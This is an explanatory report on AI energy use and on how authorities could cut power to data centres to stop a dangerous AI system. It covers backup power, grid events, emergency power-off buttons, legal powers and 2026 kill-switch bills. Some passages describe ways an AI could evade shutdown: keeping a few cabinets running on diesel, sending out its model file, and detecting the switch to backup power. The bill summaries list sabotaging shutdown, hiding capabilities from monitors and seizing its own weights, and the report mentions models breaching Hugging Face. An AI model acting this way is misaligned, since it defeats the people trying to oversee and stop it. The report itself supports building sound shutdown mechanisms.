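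Garland and Heneghan warn against estimating energy use by multiplying a typical figure per prompt by the number of prompts. In their model of how universities use AI, the most demanding tenth of requests accounts for about 60% of the energy, and a single prompt can trigger several more calls to the model. Together these effects make the simple estimate too low by a factor of about 3.4.

AI agents, which work through many steps and use other software, widen the gap further. Pizzini Cavagna, Proia and colleagues (2026) calculate in *The SIMPLE Law for Energy Cost of LLM Inference* that an agent's request takes 13 times as much energy as an ordinary one. The main reason is the length of agents' prompts, which have a median of 68,000 tokens, compared with about 1,000 in ordinary use. Reusing saved results for text that the model has already processed reduces the ratio to 4.8.

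Models now do more computation for each answer, and *Energy per Successful Goal* (2026) notes that the energy per model call can fall while the energy for the whole task rises. *Measuring the Energy Cost of Completing Tasks with Quantized Language-Model Agents* (2026) therefore divides the energy of all attempts, including failed ones, by the number of tasks completed. The same calculation can be applied to people's work.

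### Joules per word

Olin-Ammentorp makes a simple comparison between people and models. People converse at about 200 words a minute and their brains use 20 watts, so each word takes

20 × 60 / 200 = 6 joules

The brain uses 4 joules per word when a person speaks 300 words a minute, and 12 joules at 100 words a minute. At an assumed two tokens per word, Qwen 3 32B's chat figure is 0.3 joules per word, or 0.5 with the rest of the data centre included. The model uses roughly a twelfth as much energy per word as the brain.

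The weakness of this method is that it attributes all of the brain's energy use to talking, although the brain is also seeing, balancing and regulating the body. Olin-Ammentorp replies that those functions aren't optional, which is reasonable if the question is how much energy a speaker's brain needs to function. But a person who stops talking saves almost no energy. If talking adds 5% to the brain's energy use, the extra energy is about 0.3 joules per word, and the model no longer has an advantage.

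He acknowledges that the result also depends on batching. When an H100 handles only one conversation at a time, the formula above gives 12 joules per word, twice the figure for a person.

Not all of a model's words are equally useful. A reasoning model may write thousands of words that nobody reads before giving a short answer. Qwen's average reasoning response takes 2,192 joules, which a brain uses in just under two minutes. Whether the model or the brain uses less energy depends on how long the person would need to solve the same problem.

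### One maths problem, several boundaries

The American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME) is a contest for strong high-school students, with 15 problems in three hours. A student who solves all 15 in that time averages 12 minutes per problem. For models that scored above 80% on AIME problems, Yang and Armour measured 1.5 to 50 watt-hours of chip energy per correct answer, depending on the model and the hardware.

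In the 12 minutes the student spends on a problem, their 20-watt brain uses 4 watt-hours. The most efficient model uses less than that, and the least efficient uses 12 times as much. But a brain can't work without a body, and the whole body uses about 100 watts, or 20 watt-hours per problem. For a fair comparison, the models' energy use should include the rest of the data centre, which brings it to between 2.6 and 85 watt-hours per problem.

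Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, prefers a comparison that includes the energy people use before they can do the work. *Sam Altman gets defensive about AI’s massive electricity usage* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) quotes him as saying, "It also takes a lot of energy to train a human." According to Tom's Hardware's *AI energy efficiency comparisons unfair bleats Sam Altman*, he was referring to 20 years of life and all the food a person eats in that time. At 100 watts, a person uses about 17.5 megawatt-hours in 20 years. The 10²⁵-FLOP training run in the earlier example used 7 gigawatt-hours, about 400 times as much.

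A person's upbringing and an AI system's training each serve many problems, so the energy they use has to be divided among those problems. A working life of 40 years at 1,800 hours a year contains 360,000 periods of 12 minutes, and the upbringing adds 49 watt-hours to each. Training adds 7 watt-hours per problem if it is spread over a billion problems.

| What counts | Person, watt-hours per problem | Model, watt-hours per problem | Which uses less |
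|---|---|---|---|
| Extra brain energy for the task (5%); AI chips | 0.2 | 1.5–50 | Person |
| Whole brain; AI chips | 4 | 1.5–50 | Depends on the model |
| Whole body; whole data centre | 20 | 2.6–85 | Depends on the model |
| The same, plus a share of upbringing or training | 69 | 10–92 | Depends on the model |
| All upbringing or training charged to one problem | 17.5 million | 7 billion | Person |

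The most efficient model comes out ahead on the fourth line once it has solved about 105 million problems. People can't copy an education into another head, whereas every copy of a model shares the same training. (The 7 gigawatt-hours is only a stand-in, because the models that Yang and Armour tested differ widely in how much training they had.)

Other assumptions would again change which one uses less energy. A student who solved only five problems in the three hours would use three times as much energy per correct answer. Including heating, transport and schools would add a great deal to the energy used in the student's upbringing, though most of it would be used whether or not anyone did mathematics. Olin-Ammentorp finds that 25 years of human life takes as much energy as training a model with 10 billion weights. At the H100's efficiency, however, that is only enough energy to train the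 model on about half a trillion tokens, and developers now often use many times more tokens than that.

The comparison is less certain for harder work. In the physics test described earlier, the model's price per problem could have bought at most 23 kilowatt-hours of electricity. An expert's body uses about 0.8 kilowatt-hours in an eight-hour day, so the expert may well have used less energy than the model, even though the model was cheap.

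Chiel and colleagues could fairly object that contest problems and chat suit machines. They mention driving to work as easy for people and hard for AI, and joules per word don't measure that. *The carbon emissions of writing and illustrating are lower for AI* (Tomlinson, Black and colleagues, 2024), an earlier comparison, also covered work done on a page or a screen. But research, persuasion and hacking are done on screens too, and these are the abilities that most worry people who want an off switch for AI. For text-based work, the measured gap between brains and machines is often around a factor of ten and can favor either one, while arguments that energy will hold AI back depend on a gap of many millions.

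### How much more efficient AI could become

Today's chips are far from the physical limits on energy efficiency. Forethought, in what it calls a rough research note, puts them at about 10¹³ FLOP per joule. The Landauer limit allows about 3 × 10²⁰ bit erasures per joule. An operation that turns two 8-bit numbers into one 8-bit result erases at least 8 bits, which Forethought rounds up to 10 to allow for intermediate steps. The limit is then 3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP per joule, about 3 million times today's efficiency. The 200-fold improvement that chips of the present kind might achieve is far smaller.

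Progress towards the 200-fold gain has been fairly slow. Chung and colleagues compared B200s with H100s running the same language models at the same response speeds. The B200s used less energy in 88% of the comparisons, with a median saving of 35%. If every generation of chips saved 35%, a 200-fold gain would take about 12 generations. Most of the tenfold yearly fall in the energy needed for a given AI task has therefore probably come from better models and software.

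Some of the remaining savings need no new technology. Most of the configurations that Yang and Armour tested used at least twice as much energy as another that scored just as well, and storing the weights in 8 bits instead of 16 saved about a quarter of the energy with almost no loss of accuracy. Biology may suggest other savings. Artificial neurons have much simpler branches than real ones, and Wu and colleagues found that giving them more realistic branches let image-recognition networks perform as well with a quarter as many neurons. These networks had the same number of weights but passed fewer results between layers, which could save energy because moving data uses most of it.

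Forethought thinks software could eventually make training about 10¹² times more efficient. It estimates that a person learns over a lifetime with about 10²⁴ FLOP, a hundred-thousandth of what it expected a future frontier model to use. It then allows for a further gain of 10⁴ to 10¹⁰ times, because people learn from poor data and brains are unlikely to have the best possible algorithms. This is much more speculative than the chip estimate, since nobody knows how to count a brain's FLOP. H100s would need about 700 megawatt-hours for 10²⁴ FLOP, 40 times what a human body uses in 20 years. Chips 200 times as efficient would need 3.5 megawatt-hours, a fifth of what the body uses.

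The 200-fold gain alone would make it much harder to use electricity supply to control the training of models like today's. The 10-megawatt training run would need only 50 kilowatts for the same 29 days, which is no more than Québec's threshold for blockchain customers. So far, developers have used efficiency gains to build more capable models instead of using less power. If they continue, the most capable systems would still come from very visible sites, but people would be able to train models as capable as today's in an ordinary server room.

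### From one server to a gigawatt

Serving can account for up to 90% of the energy a model uses over its lifetime, according to Pizzini Cavagna and colleagues, but a single copy needs little power. The two H100s in the earlier example draw about 2 kilowatts, including their share of the equipment, which is about as much as a kettle. Training took 10 megawatts. By Yang and Armour's figures, 2 kilowatts would produce between 24 and 780 correct AIME answers an hour if the chips always had full batches, compared with the student's five.

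A system this small is easy to unplug but hard to find, while for a gigawatt site the reverse is true.

| Power | What it can run | Finding it | Cutting it off |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 kilowatts | One copy of a model with 100 billion weights, on two H100s | Its demand looks like a household appliance's | Anyone in the room can unplug it |
| 8–12 kilowatts | A server with eight H100s, enough for a model with 400 billion weights | It blends in with an office or small business | One breaker in the building, if somebody knows which building |
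| Over 100 kilowatts | A cabinet of 72 recent chips, serving many users at once | The utility sees a sizeable customer, but many ordinary businesses use as much | A breaker at the cabinet, or the building's supply if it has no backup |
| 10 megawatts | A 10²⁵-FLOP training run in 29 days, or about 5,000 copies of the finished model | Satellites can reliably find it, and the utility knows its address | The site's own breakers, or its grid supply once the backup power runs out; copies elsewhere keep running |
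| 1 gigawatt | The largest training runs, or a service with a vast number of users | Visible from the start of construction | The operator's switchgear, or the grid supply together with any generators on site; many customers lose service |

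## Whether cutting the grid connection stops a data centre

If a utility disconnects a large AI site, the computers will usually keep running, because operators design data centres to survive a loss of grid power. How long they run depends on the site's own power supply. Some sites have only a few minutes of battery power, while many have enough diesel for a day or more. A growing number have their own power stations and may never have used the grid.

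### Batteries, then generators

When grid power stops, the batteries take over first. NERC, which sets reliability standards for the North American grid, describes the main designs of uninterruptible power supply in its *Incident Review Considering Simultaneous Voltage-Sensitive Load Reductions*. In one design, each unit supplies 2 to 5 megawatts. The computers at a 100-megawatt site use about 77 megawatts, so they would need roughly 15 to 40 of these units. Other operators spread the batteries among the racks, in units of 3 or 4 kilowatts. Some use a heavy flywheel to keep a generator turning while a diesel engine starts.

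The generators usually take over in less than a minute. Running a 100-megawatt site for five minutes takes about 8 megawatt-hours of storage, while running it for a day takes 2,400, so sites usually rely on diesel for long outages. A large diesel generator produces around 3 megawatts, which means the site would need at least 34 of them, plus spares.

Some data centres have no generators. A reader's comment under Slashdot's *US Grid Operator PJM Proposes Forcing Data Center Off Grid During Emergencies*, apparently by someone who knows the industry, describes new data centres that serve AI models and have only batteries for backup. The batteries last four or five minutes, long enough for the servers to shut down, and computers at another site answer the requests. Cutting the grid supply would stop such a site within minutes, but the same models also run elsewhere, which is why the operator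 can do without generators.

### A 100-megawatt site on diesel

A litre of diesel contains about 10 kilowatt-hours of energy, and a large generator turns roughly 40% of that into electricity. A site drawing 100 megawatts therefore burns

100,000 kilowatts / (10 × 0.4 kilowatt-hours per litre) = 25,000 litres an hour

The same commenter says most operators store enough fuel for 24 to 48 hours. If that informal figure applied to this site, its tanks would hold 600,000 to 1.2 million litres.

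| Time since the grid cut | What powers the site | What it needs |
|---|---|---|
| First minute or so | Batteries | Nothing |
| Up to 24–48 hours | Diesel generators | 25,000 litres an hour from its own tanks |
| After that | Diesel generators, if deliveries continue | A 34,000-litre road tanker about every 80 minutes |

A gigawatt site running entirely on diesel would need a tanker delivery every eight minutes, which would be very hard to sustain. Diesel can therefore probably power the largest sites only during temporary grid outages.

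However, these times assume that the whole site keeps running. If the operator switched off half the load, the fuel would last about twice as long. A single cabinet of 72 recent AI chips draws about 130 kilowatts with its cooling, so the fuel that runs the whole site for one day could in principle run that cabinet for two years. In practice, a 3-megawatt generator wastes fuel at such a low load, and diesel deteriorates in storage, but the cabinet could still run for months. A dangerous system that needed only a few cabinets could therefore keep running long after the grid connection was cut, if it could keep those cabinets on and shut down the rest.

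Even 24 hours of diesel would give a site enough time to send the one-terabyte model file in the earlier example about ten times. The switch to backup power might also alert an AI system that could read the building's monitoring data. For both reasons, anyone shutting down the site would want to cut its network connections before its grid supply.

### Data centres that left the grid

In the executive summary of their white paper, Colgan and colleagues don't name the two events in which backup power kept data centres running. They are probably two of the three that PJM has described in northern Virginia, which has the world's largest concentration of data centres. PJM runs the grid for 67 million people between Washington, D.C., and Chicago.

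| Date | Load that left the grid | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 10 July 2024 | About 1,500 megawatts | Data centres moved to backup power, and most of the load stayed off the grid for hours |
| 17 February 2025 | About 1,500 megawatts | Data centres dropped off the grid suddenly because of voltage problems |
| 22 July 2026 | About 3,800 megawatts | Data centres moved to backup power and returned within 30 minutes |

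Estimates of the second event's size differ. Energy Connects' *Data Centers Pose Threat to Electric Grids, US Regulator Says* quotes NERC's chief engineer as putting it at 1.8 gigawatts.

The 2024 event began when a device that protects a transmission line from lightning failed and caused a short circuit. Automatic equipment disconnected the line, then repeatedly tried to reconnect it, which produced six faults in 82 seconds. Each fault lasted less than a tenth of a second, but many data centres count such disturbances. If they detect about three within a minute, they switch to backup power and stay there until somebody switches them back by hand. About 1,260 megawatts of demand left the grid at the third fault. Data Center Dynamics' *Virginia narrowly avoided power cuts when 60 data centers dropped off* puts the number of sites involved at 60.

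In July 2026, part of a power line pulled out of its metal fitting. According to the preliminary findings in Wharton's *July 22, 2026 Dominion Load Transfer Event* (2026), a presentation by PJM and the local utility, Dominion, the first 2,970 megawatts of data-centre load left the grid about 24 seconds after the line first disconnected. With less power flowing, grid voltage rose, which caused a second group of data centres, drawing about 1,099 megawatts, to leave too. Operators had to reduce generation quickly and restored the balance between supply and demand in about nine minutes.

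In both events, the data centres disconnected themselves while the grid could still have supplied them. This is good evidence that backup systems can take over thousands of megawatts without warning, but weaker evidence of how they would cope with a deliberate cut lasting days. The grid operators measured the events from outside the data centres, so they could tell that the load had moved but not whether every computer stayed on.

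There is some evidence that backup generators can keep a data centre running for a day. In July 2026, Axios reported that a small off-grid data centre in Virginia ran on its backup diesel generators when it lost its gas turbines for 24 hours.

The Virginia events also suggest that a large grid can tolerate the sudden loss of an AI site. The largest AI site could draw around 1,350 megawatts, a little over a third of the demand the grid lost in July 2026, when PJM found no significant effect on reliability. A small grid is less able to tolerate such a loss. Utility Dive lists four occasions between 2022 and 2025 when faults in Ireland's transmission system led data centres to reduce their demand, by 74 megawatts in the first and 387 megawatts in the most recent.

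Regulators now want data centres to stay connected during brief faults. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which oversees interstate electricity in the United States, ordered NERC to submit its first standards for computing sites by the end of 2026. Minimum requirements for tolerating voltage changes should follow in 2027. In Ireland, the grid operators have proposed letting data centres use backup power during a voltage dip, but generally requiring them to restore 90% of their demand within half a second of the voltage recovering. Such rules would keep data centres from leaving the grid unnecessarily, but wouldn't prevent them from using backup power when the grid supply is lost.

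### Moving demand without stopping the computers

Grid operators cut off customers when there isn't enough electricity. During the winter storm of February 2021, the Texas grid operator ordered utilities to disconnect customers, and by the early hours of 15 February they had cut about 10,500 megawatts of demand, nearly eight times what the largest AI site could draw. Grid operators can therefore cut a lot of demand quickly, but most of the customers who lost power in Texas had no backup generators.

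A Texas law passed in 2025, Senate Bill 6, makes it easier to cut off large users first. It covers sites of 75 megawatts or more, and new ones must have equipment that lets the utility disconnect them in an emergency. If a site has enough backup generation, the grid operator can also tell it to run its generators or reduce its demand. The law doesn't give the utility a way to shut down those generators itself.

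In January 2026, during another winter storm, a US Department of Energy order allowed PJM to direct data centres to run their backup generators as a last resort before it cut off other customers. Under PJM's *Notice Regarding Behind the Meter Emergency Procedure* (2026), the instruction passes from PJM to transmission line owners, then to local electricity suppliers, and then to the data centres. Under a later version of the procedure, summarised in PJM's *Manual 13 Revision 98 Executive Summary* (2026), large users must be ready to switch to backup power and disconnect from the utility within 15 minutes of the instruction.

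The Department of Energy gave PJM similar authority for four days in October, according to T&D World's *Largest US Grid Operator PJM Triggers 'Maximum Gen Alert'*. The department estimates that the country has more than 35 gigawatts of unused backup generation. News From The States reported in August that PJM had never had to use these emergency powers, so the 15-minute target has probably not been tested in practice.

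In August 2026, PJM proposed a more permanent arrangement, called an Interim Resource Adequacy Service. It expects demand to grow by 32 gigawatts between 2024 and 2030, with data centres accounting for 30 of them, according to the American Public Power Association. Under the proposal, new users of 50 megawatts or more would have to bring enough new generation to cover their demand, or accept that utilities would reduce their supply before anyone else's in an emergency. Users with backup generators could switch to them, according to PJM's *Interim Resource Adequacy Service Proposal* (2026).

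FERC rejected most of the plan on 9 October. It found that the curtailment rules intruded on the states' jurisdiction and might discriminate against large users, as Howland reports in *FERC rejects most of PJM’s large load interconnection plan* (2026). Fox 32 Chicago's *Feds reject parts of plan aimed at protecting Chicago electricity customers* quotes FERC commissioner David Rosner, who thinks that data centres without critical functions should lose power before ordinary customers, but that state regulators have to make the rules.

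Even if FERC had approved the whole plan, it would not have been much use for stopping an AI system. The plan was meant to free up electricity for other customers, which happens whether a data centre shuts down or switches to its own diesel generators. But an AI system can keep running on generator power. A rule meant to stop it would have to forbid the operator from starting the generators, while PJM's emergency procedure requires the operator to start them.

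Agreements to reduce computing itself come closer to an off switch. Google's agreements with utilities, which cover up to a gigawatt, let it meet its commitment by postponing work that can wait. But Google chooses which work to postpone, and it agreed to do so to help the grid. A company that didn't want to stop a particular AI system could keep it running and pause other work.

FERC did approve one part of PJM's plan that would help in an emergency, a register of all sites that draw at least 50 megawatts. PJM proposed recording each site's location and size, whether it has backup generation, and what fuel it uses, all of which people would need to know when planning to shut a site down. The register wouldn't show which AI models were running at a site, and it might not include sites that generate all their own electricity.

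### Private power stations

The amount of on-site generation that developers planned grew very quickly in 2026, although different organisations count it differently.

| Who counted, and when | What they counted | In development | Of which under construction | Already operating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BloombergNEF, March | On-site gas plants at data centres worldwide | 114 gigawatts | 7.5 gigawatts | 2 gigawatts |
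| Cleanview, June | On-site generation that data-centre developers have announced | About 88 gigawatts | About 1 gigawatt | About 2 gigawatts |
| Global Energy Monitor, August | US gas plants built mainly for data centres | 189 gigawatts | 16.9 gigawatts | Not included |

The first row comes from Bloomberg Government's *Data Centers Plan to Boost On-Site Gas Power 57-Fold, BNEF Says* (2026), the second from the market-research company Cleanview, and the third from Martos's *U.S. gas power proposals tied to data centers nearly double*. Her total may be higher partly because it includes plants dedicated to data centres as well as those behind a data centre's own meter, as Global Energy Monitor (2026) explains in its notes.

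Developers will probably never build much of this proposed gas capacity. Martos told Axios that it is nearly impossible to distinguish serious proposals from wishful ones (*A stunning U.S. gas build-out is coming — maybe*, 2026). Manufacturers have long waiting lists for large turbines, so some developers are buying piston engines and smaller turbines derived from aircraft engines.

Still, the capacity of these plants is growing quickly. A later Cleanview update, *Data Center Developers Have Announced More Than 100 GW*, reports that operating capacity had nearly doubled since June and capacity under construction had roughly quadrupled, which would put each at about 4 gigawatts. Anthropic had gone from an insignificant buyer of this kind of power to one of the largest.

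Four gigawatts is only about 3% of the world's data-centre capacity. S&P Global expects power plants at data centres to support 22 to 32 gigawatts of demand by the end of the decade, or 26% of new North American capacity. This is somewhat higher than the IEA's forecast for on-site gas. On either forecast, most data centres would depend on the grid for everyday power, but the exceptions include some of the most important AI sites. Satellite images commissioned by Cleanview show nearly 60 turbines at two sites belonging to Musk's xAI.

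Cleanview's *Data Center Developers Want to Build Their Own Power Plants* describes a site in Virginia that has no grid supply to cut. The operator, Vantage, faced a wait of many years for a connection, so it brought in eight gas turbines by truck and has run the site entirely on them since September 2025. Vantage plans to connect to the grid eventually. If it keeps the turbines after that, they could provide backup power for as long as gas is supplied, even if the utility disconnects the site.

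### Three places to cut

People can cut a data centre's power at the grid connection, inside the building or through its fuel supply. Only a cut inside the building is reliably fast, because it can disconnect the computers from the batteries and generators as well as the grid.

Many data centres have an emergency power-off button for each computer room, usually near the exit. Pressing it sends a current through a coil in each of the room's breakers, which releases a spring and opens the contacts. In a typical design, it also disconnects the room's batteries, because firefighters need to know that the equipment has no power before they use water on it. The button's circuit doesn't depend on the computers it switches off, so an AI system that controlled every server in the room couldn't block it through software. Once the breakers are open, staff can padlock them in that position.

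Each of these buttons typically covers one room, so stopping a large campus means pressing many of them or opening breakers further upstream. If the racks contain their own batteries, opening an upstream breaker leaves the servers running for a few minutes, unless the emergency circuit switches those batteries off too. Operators also worry that somebody will press a button by mistake, and some don't install the buttons where safety codes allow them to be omitted.

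Suppliers can refuse to deliver diesel, or police can stop the tankers, but this works slowly because the site already has fuel in its tanks. It has no effect while the site can still get power from the grid.

Cutting off gas can be much faster. A 100-megawatt gas plant of the same efficiency as the diesel generators burns about 25,000 cubic metres of gas an hour, a thousand times the volume of diesel. Few sites could store enough to last long, so most rely on a continuous supply through a pipeline. If the pipeline company closes a valve, the turbines stop once they have used the gas left in the pipe, which might take minutes or hours depending on the pipe's size and length. Any diesel backup then takes over. Cutting off a whole pipeline could affect other customers, but closing a valve on a branch that serves only the data centre would avoid this.

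Governments can also refuse a gas supply before a site opens. In July 2026, according to Axios, New Mexico's top land official rejected a pipeline for Project Jupiter, a planned 2.5-gigawatt campus for Oracle and OpenAI that would run on fuel cells. The decision could contribute to a years-long delay. Such a refusal can prevent a site from operating, but it comes too early to stop a particular AI system that has gone wrong.

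| Where to cut | Who controls it | How soon the computers stop |
|---|---|---|
| Grid connection | Utility or grid operator | Minutes with batteries alone; a day or more with diesel; not at all if the site generates its own power |
| Inside the building | Data centre operator and its staff | Seconds, or a few minutes if the racks have their own batteries |
| Diesel deliveries | Fuel suppliers, or police who can block the roads | When the tanks are empty, and only if the site has no other power |
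| Gas supply | Pipeline company | Minutes to hours, plus however long any backup lasts |

A site could have a grid connection, gas turbines and diesel generators. To stop it from outside, the authorities would need a utility, a pipeline company and fuel suppliers to act together, and would then have to wait for the diesel tanks to run dry. The data centre's own staff could stop it much faster. If the staff refused, the quickest way to cut the power might be to send somebody into the building, which depends on who has the legal authority to do so.

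## Who could order a power cut, and what it would damage

If a data centre's operators won't shut down a dangerous AI system, someone else needs the authority to make them do it or to cut off the electricity without their agreement. American officials have several powers that nearly allow this. But legislators wrote the main powers over electricity to keep customers supplied, and the powers most likely to stop the computers in one building belong to judges and police.

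### What American law already allows

| Who | Existing power | Could it cut off one AI site? | How fast, at best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Energy secretary | Order emergency connections and deliveries of electricity | Probably not | Hours |
| Energy secretary, after the president declares a grid security emergency | Order measures that protect or restore the grid | Perhaps, if the AI is attacking the grid | Hours |
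| State utility regulator | Set the terms on which utilities serve customers | Yes in principle, by changing those terms | Usually weeks or months |
| Utility | Disconnect customers who don't pay or whose equipment is dangerous | Only on grounds like these | At once for a hazard, after notice for a debt |
| Court | Order a company to stop or prevent harm | Yes, if somebody brings a valid claim | Hours or days |
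| Police | Seize computers under a search warrant | Yes, by unplugging and removing them | Hours or days, once they have evidence |

Section 202(c) of the Federal Power Act lets the US energy secretary issue emergency orders about electricity supply. The Department of Energy used it in January 2026 to let the grid operator PJM direct data centres to run their backup generators. The secretary can act without notice or a hearing when electricity is short or an emergency arises from "other causes", which might include a rogue AI. But the section only lets the secretary require the connection of facilities and the generation, delivery, interchange or transmission of electricity, which does not include disconnecting a customer.

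Section 215A is more promising because it covers malicious electronic acts that threaten the grid's control systems and lets the secretary give orders to owners, operators and users of critical electric infrastructure. If an AI had broken into several utilities, the secretary could argue that disconnecting its data centre would protect the grid. The argument would be much weaker if the AI were attacking banks. An order lasts at most 15 days unless the secretary renews it.

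States, and local governments that own utilities, have most of the authority over ordinary customers' electricity service. A local government can act quickly when it owns the utility. In August 2020, the mayor of Los Angeles had the city's utility cut power to a house in the Hollywood Hills whose occupants kept holding large parties despite pandemic rules. The conduct had nothing to do with electricity, but the city cut the power only after warnings. A data center would probably be harder to shut down than a house because its operator would have more lawyers and backup diesel generators.

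Colgan and colleagues consider the courts the realistic route to a forced shutdown. A federal judge can issue a temporary restraining order without hearing the other side if sworn evidence shows that waiting would cause immediate and irreparable injury. The order lasts up to 14 days, and the judge can extend it. The order could require the data centre operator to cut the power by opening its own breakers.

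It is less certain whether a judge could give such an order to a utility that has done nothing wrong. In *United States v. New York Telephone Co.* (1977), the Supreme Court upheld an order that made a telephone company help the FBI record the numbers a suspect dialled, though the company was not accused of any wrongdoing. But that order required little of the company, whereas disconnecting a data centre could do enormous damage to the utility's own customer.

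Courts have also authorised the removal of particular machines. In February 2011, Microsoft sued the unknown operators of Rustock, a network of hijacked computers that sent spam. In March, it seized Rustock's control servers from five hosting companies in seven cities, with a court order and help from US marshals. A similar operation could work against an AI running on a known set of servers, but Microsoft had time to find all of Rustock's control servers before seizing them.

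A search warrant may be harder to get if no person has broken the law. The Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *AI models are escaping their cages. It's time for a kill switch* (2026) notes that the breach of Hugging Face by OpenAI's models would have been a felony if a human had done it. Police need probable cause to believe the computers hold evidence of a crime or were used in one, and computer crimes generally require a person who intended to commit them. Investigators could probably get a warrant if they suspected a human hacker, but their legal grounds might be weaker once they knew the AI had acted alone.

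### Broader emergency powers in Britain

Britain's Civil Contingencies Act 2004 fits the problem better. It lets ministers make emergency regulations when an event threatens serious damage to human welfare, including by disrupting communications, health services or supplies of money, food or energy. The regulations can allow property to be confiscated or destroyed, so they could probably authorise disconnecting a data centre. Ministers must show that the measures are proportionate and that existing law might not be enough. Parliament must approve the regulations within seven days of receiving them, and they lapse after 30 days.

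An older British law, the Energy Act 1976, lets ministers prohibit the supply or use of electricity in an emergency. But much like the American law, it doesn't cover emergencies that leave fuel and electricity supplies unaffected.

Under the European Union's AI Act, the European Commission can require the provider of a general-purpose AI model to restrict, withdraw or recall it. That could end a commercial service, but a system that its provider could no longer control would keep running until somebody stopped the computers.

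### The proposals of 2026

The *AI Kill Switch Act*, a bill before the U.S. Congress, would let the secretary of homeland security order AI developers to restrict or shut down their systems in an emergency. Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced it on 23 July 2026. Developers would have to be able to stop a model from answering requests, suspend particular accounts, cut off all users and shut the system down. The secretary would act through the director of the government's cybersecurity agency and would first have to consult the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence.

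The secretary could give an order only after determining that a "covered incident" had occurred. There are four kinds:

- The system sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down.
- It does something its developer or operator didn't intend that kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million in damage.
- It hides a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
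- It pursues a goal that its developer or operator didn't intend, for example by getting unauthorised access to its own weights.

The last two let the secretary act before anyone is hurt, but none of the four covers incidents during structured testing. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) notes that the Hugging Face breach, which OpenAI disclosed two days before the bill's introduction, began in such a test and involved an unreleased OpenAI model. The bill might therefore not have applied to the breach.

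The bill covers only systems that took more than $100 million of computing to develop, and applies only to companies that earned at least $500 million in the previous year from offering such a system to others. In Colgan and colleagues' scenario of an adapted model in a shared data centre, the mid-sized firm running the model would probably earn too little to be covered. The original developer would be covered but would not control the adapted copy. The secretary could close this gap, because the bill requires the definitions of covered systems and companies to be updated every year.

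A developer that defied an emergency order would face a penalty of up to $20 million a day. In the earlier example, a day's shutdown cost the developer $50 million, so paying the penalty would be cheaper than complying. The attorney general could also ask a court to intervene, and that threat might deter a large company more than the penalty.

Broadband Breakfast reported on 26 November that the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee. Lieu wants Congress to pass it before the session ends in early January, after which someone would have to reintroduce it.

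The AI Emergency Button Act, a bill from Republican senator John Kennedy, would let companies decide when to shut down their AI models. Anyone selling an advanced AI model in the United States would have to build in a kill switch, but the government could not order its use, according to Anews' *US Senate blocks AI 'kill switch' bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026). On 16 September, Kennedy asked the Senate to speed the bill through by unanimous consent, but Rand Paul, another Republican, objected. Paul asked whether doctors would need a kill switch for software that analyses prescriptions, and proposed that a bipartisan committee study the risks first. Kennedy refused because he thought another study would cause delay. The Senate could still consider the bill under its normal procedure.

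A switch controlled by a company helps only if the company wants to use it. The FRONTIER Act, introduced in the House in July, would let the commerce secretary suspend or restrict a company's AI development if the company's actions posed an "imminent catastrophic risk", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026).

A bill proposed in October would let the Commerce Department ask a judge to halt a dangerous AI model, but no official could suspend one on their own authority. According to Mehr News Agency's *تلاش آنتروپیک برای دخالت در قانونگذاری هوش مصنوعی*, a Persian-language report citing Reuters and Politico, the danger would have to be foreseeable, imminent and large enough to cause more than $1 billion in damage or to kill or injure more than 50 people. It would also have to come from biological weapons, a cyberattack or a model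 evading its developer's controls.

California first considered requiring a shutdown capability in 2024, in a bill (SB 1047) that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed. On 18 September 2026, he signed an executive order on the same subject, which directed officials to work with outside experts and recommend changes to state law by 16 November. The order did not create a kill switch (CBS News, *Newsom order forms California AI panel to study "kill switch" creation*, 2026).

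*Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) describes a report recommending that state officials be able to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* reports that this power would apply when companies refuse to contain a system themselves. Large developers would also have to show in advance that they could shut their models down.

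California's plan relies on developers and the cloud companies that rent them computers. Al Bayan's *كاليفورنيا تتحرك لانتزاع زر إيقاف الذكاء الاصطناعي من الشركات*, an Arabic-language newspaper report, lists halting training, disabling agents and restricting access among the measures developers would prepare. Independent testers would regularly check that models couldn't resist a shutdown or copy themselves to other servers. According to the state's report, models already running on independent servers elsewhere would be difficult to disable.

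| Proposal | Who could order a shutdown | Who would carry it out | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act | Homeland security secretary | Developer | In a House committee |
| AI Emergency Button Act | The company itself | The company | Denied fast-track passage in the Senate |
| FRONTIER Act | Commerce secretary | Developer | Introduced in the House |
| October bill | A judge, at the Commerce Department's request | Developer | Proposed |
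| California's recommendations | State officials | Developer, with its cloud providers | Need legislation; legislators return on 7 December |

All five place requirements on the developer. A developer could comply by cutting power to its own computers, but a government that wanted a utility to disconnect a site would still have to rely on the older laws.

The new Congress in January may be more receptive. Democrats will hold at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*. But President Trump, who has called the claim that AI will destroy the world a hoax, could veto a bill, and overriding a veto takes 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate. In *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, Wiblin sees some signs that kill switches could win that many votes in both chambers, though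 he is less sure of this than of support for tighter chip export controls.

### Choosing a narrower switch

A power cut is only one way to stop a harmful system. *AI Kill Switches*, a November 2026 guide by Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), describes switches at several levels, from the hardware and buildings an AI runs on to the software and networks it acts through. Each level has an "intervention owner", who has the technical control needed to carry out an order and may not be the developer.

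Every level also has narrow and broad options. A network company can block one address or disconnect many, and an operator of physical infrastructure can disconnect one chip or an entire data centre.

The best measure depends on the incident. If a criminal is using a commercial AI service, the company can block the criminal's address or account without affecting other customers. A power cut would take the service away from all its customers, and the criminal could sign up with another provider. An AI agent that has escaped without its operator's knowledge may require several broad measures at once, which different companies would have to coordinate.

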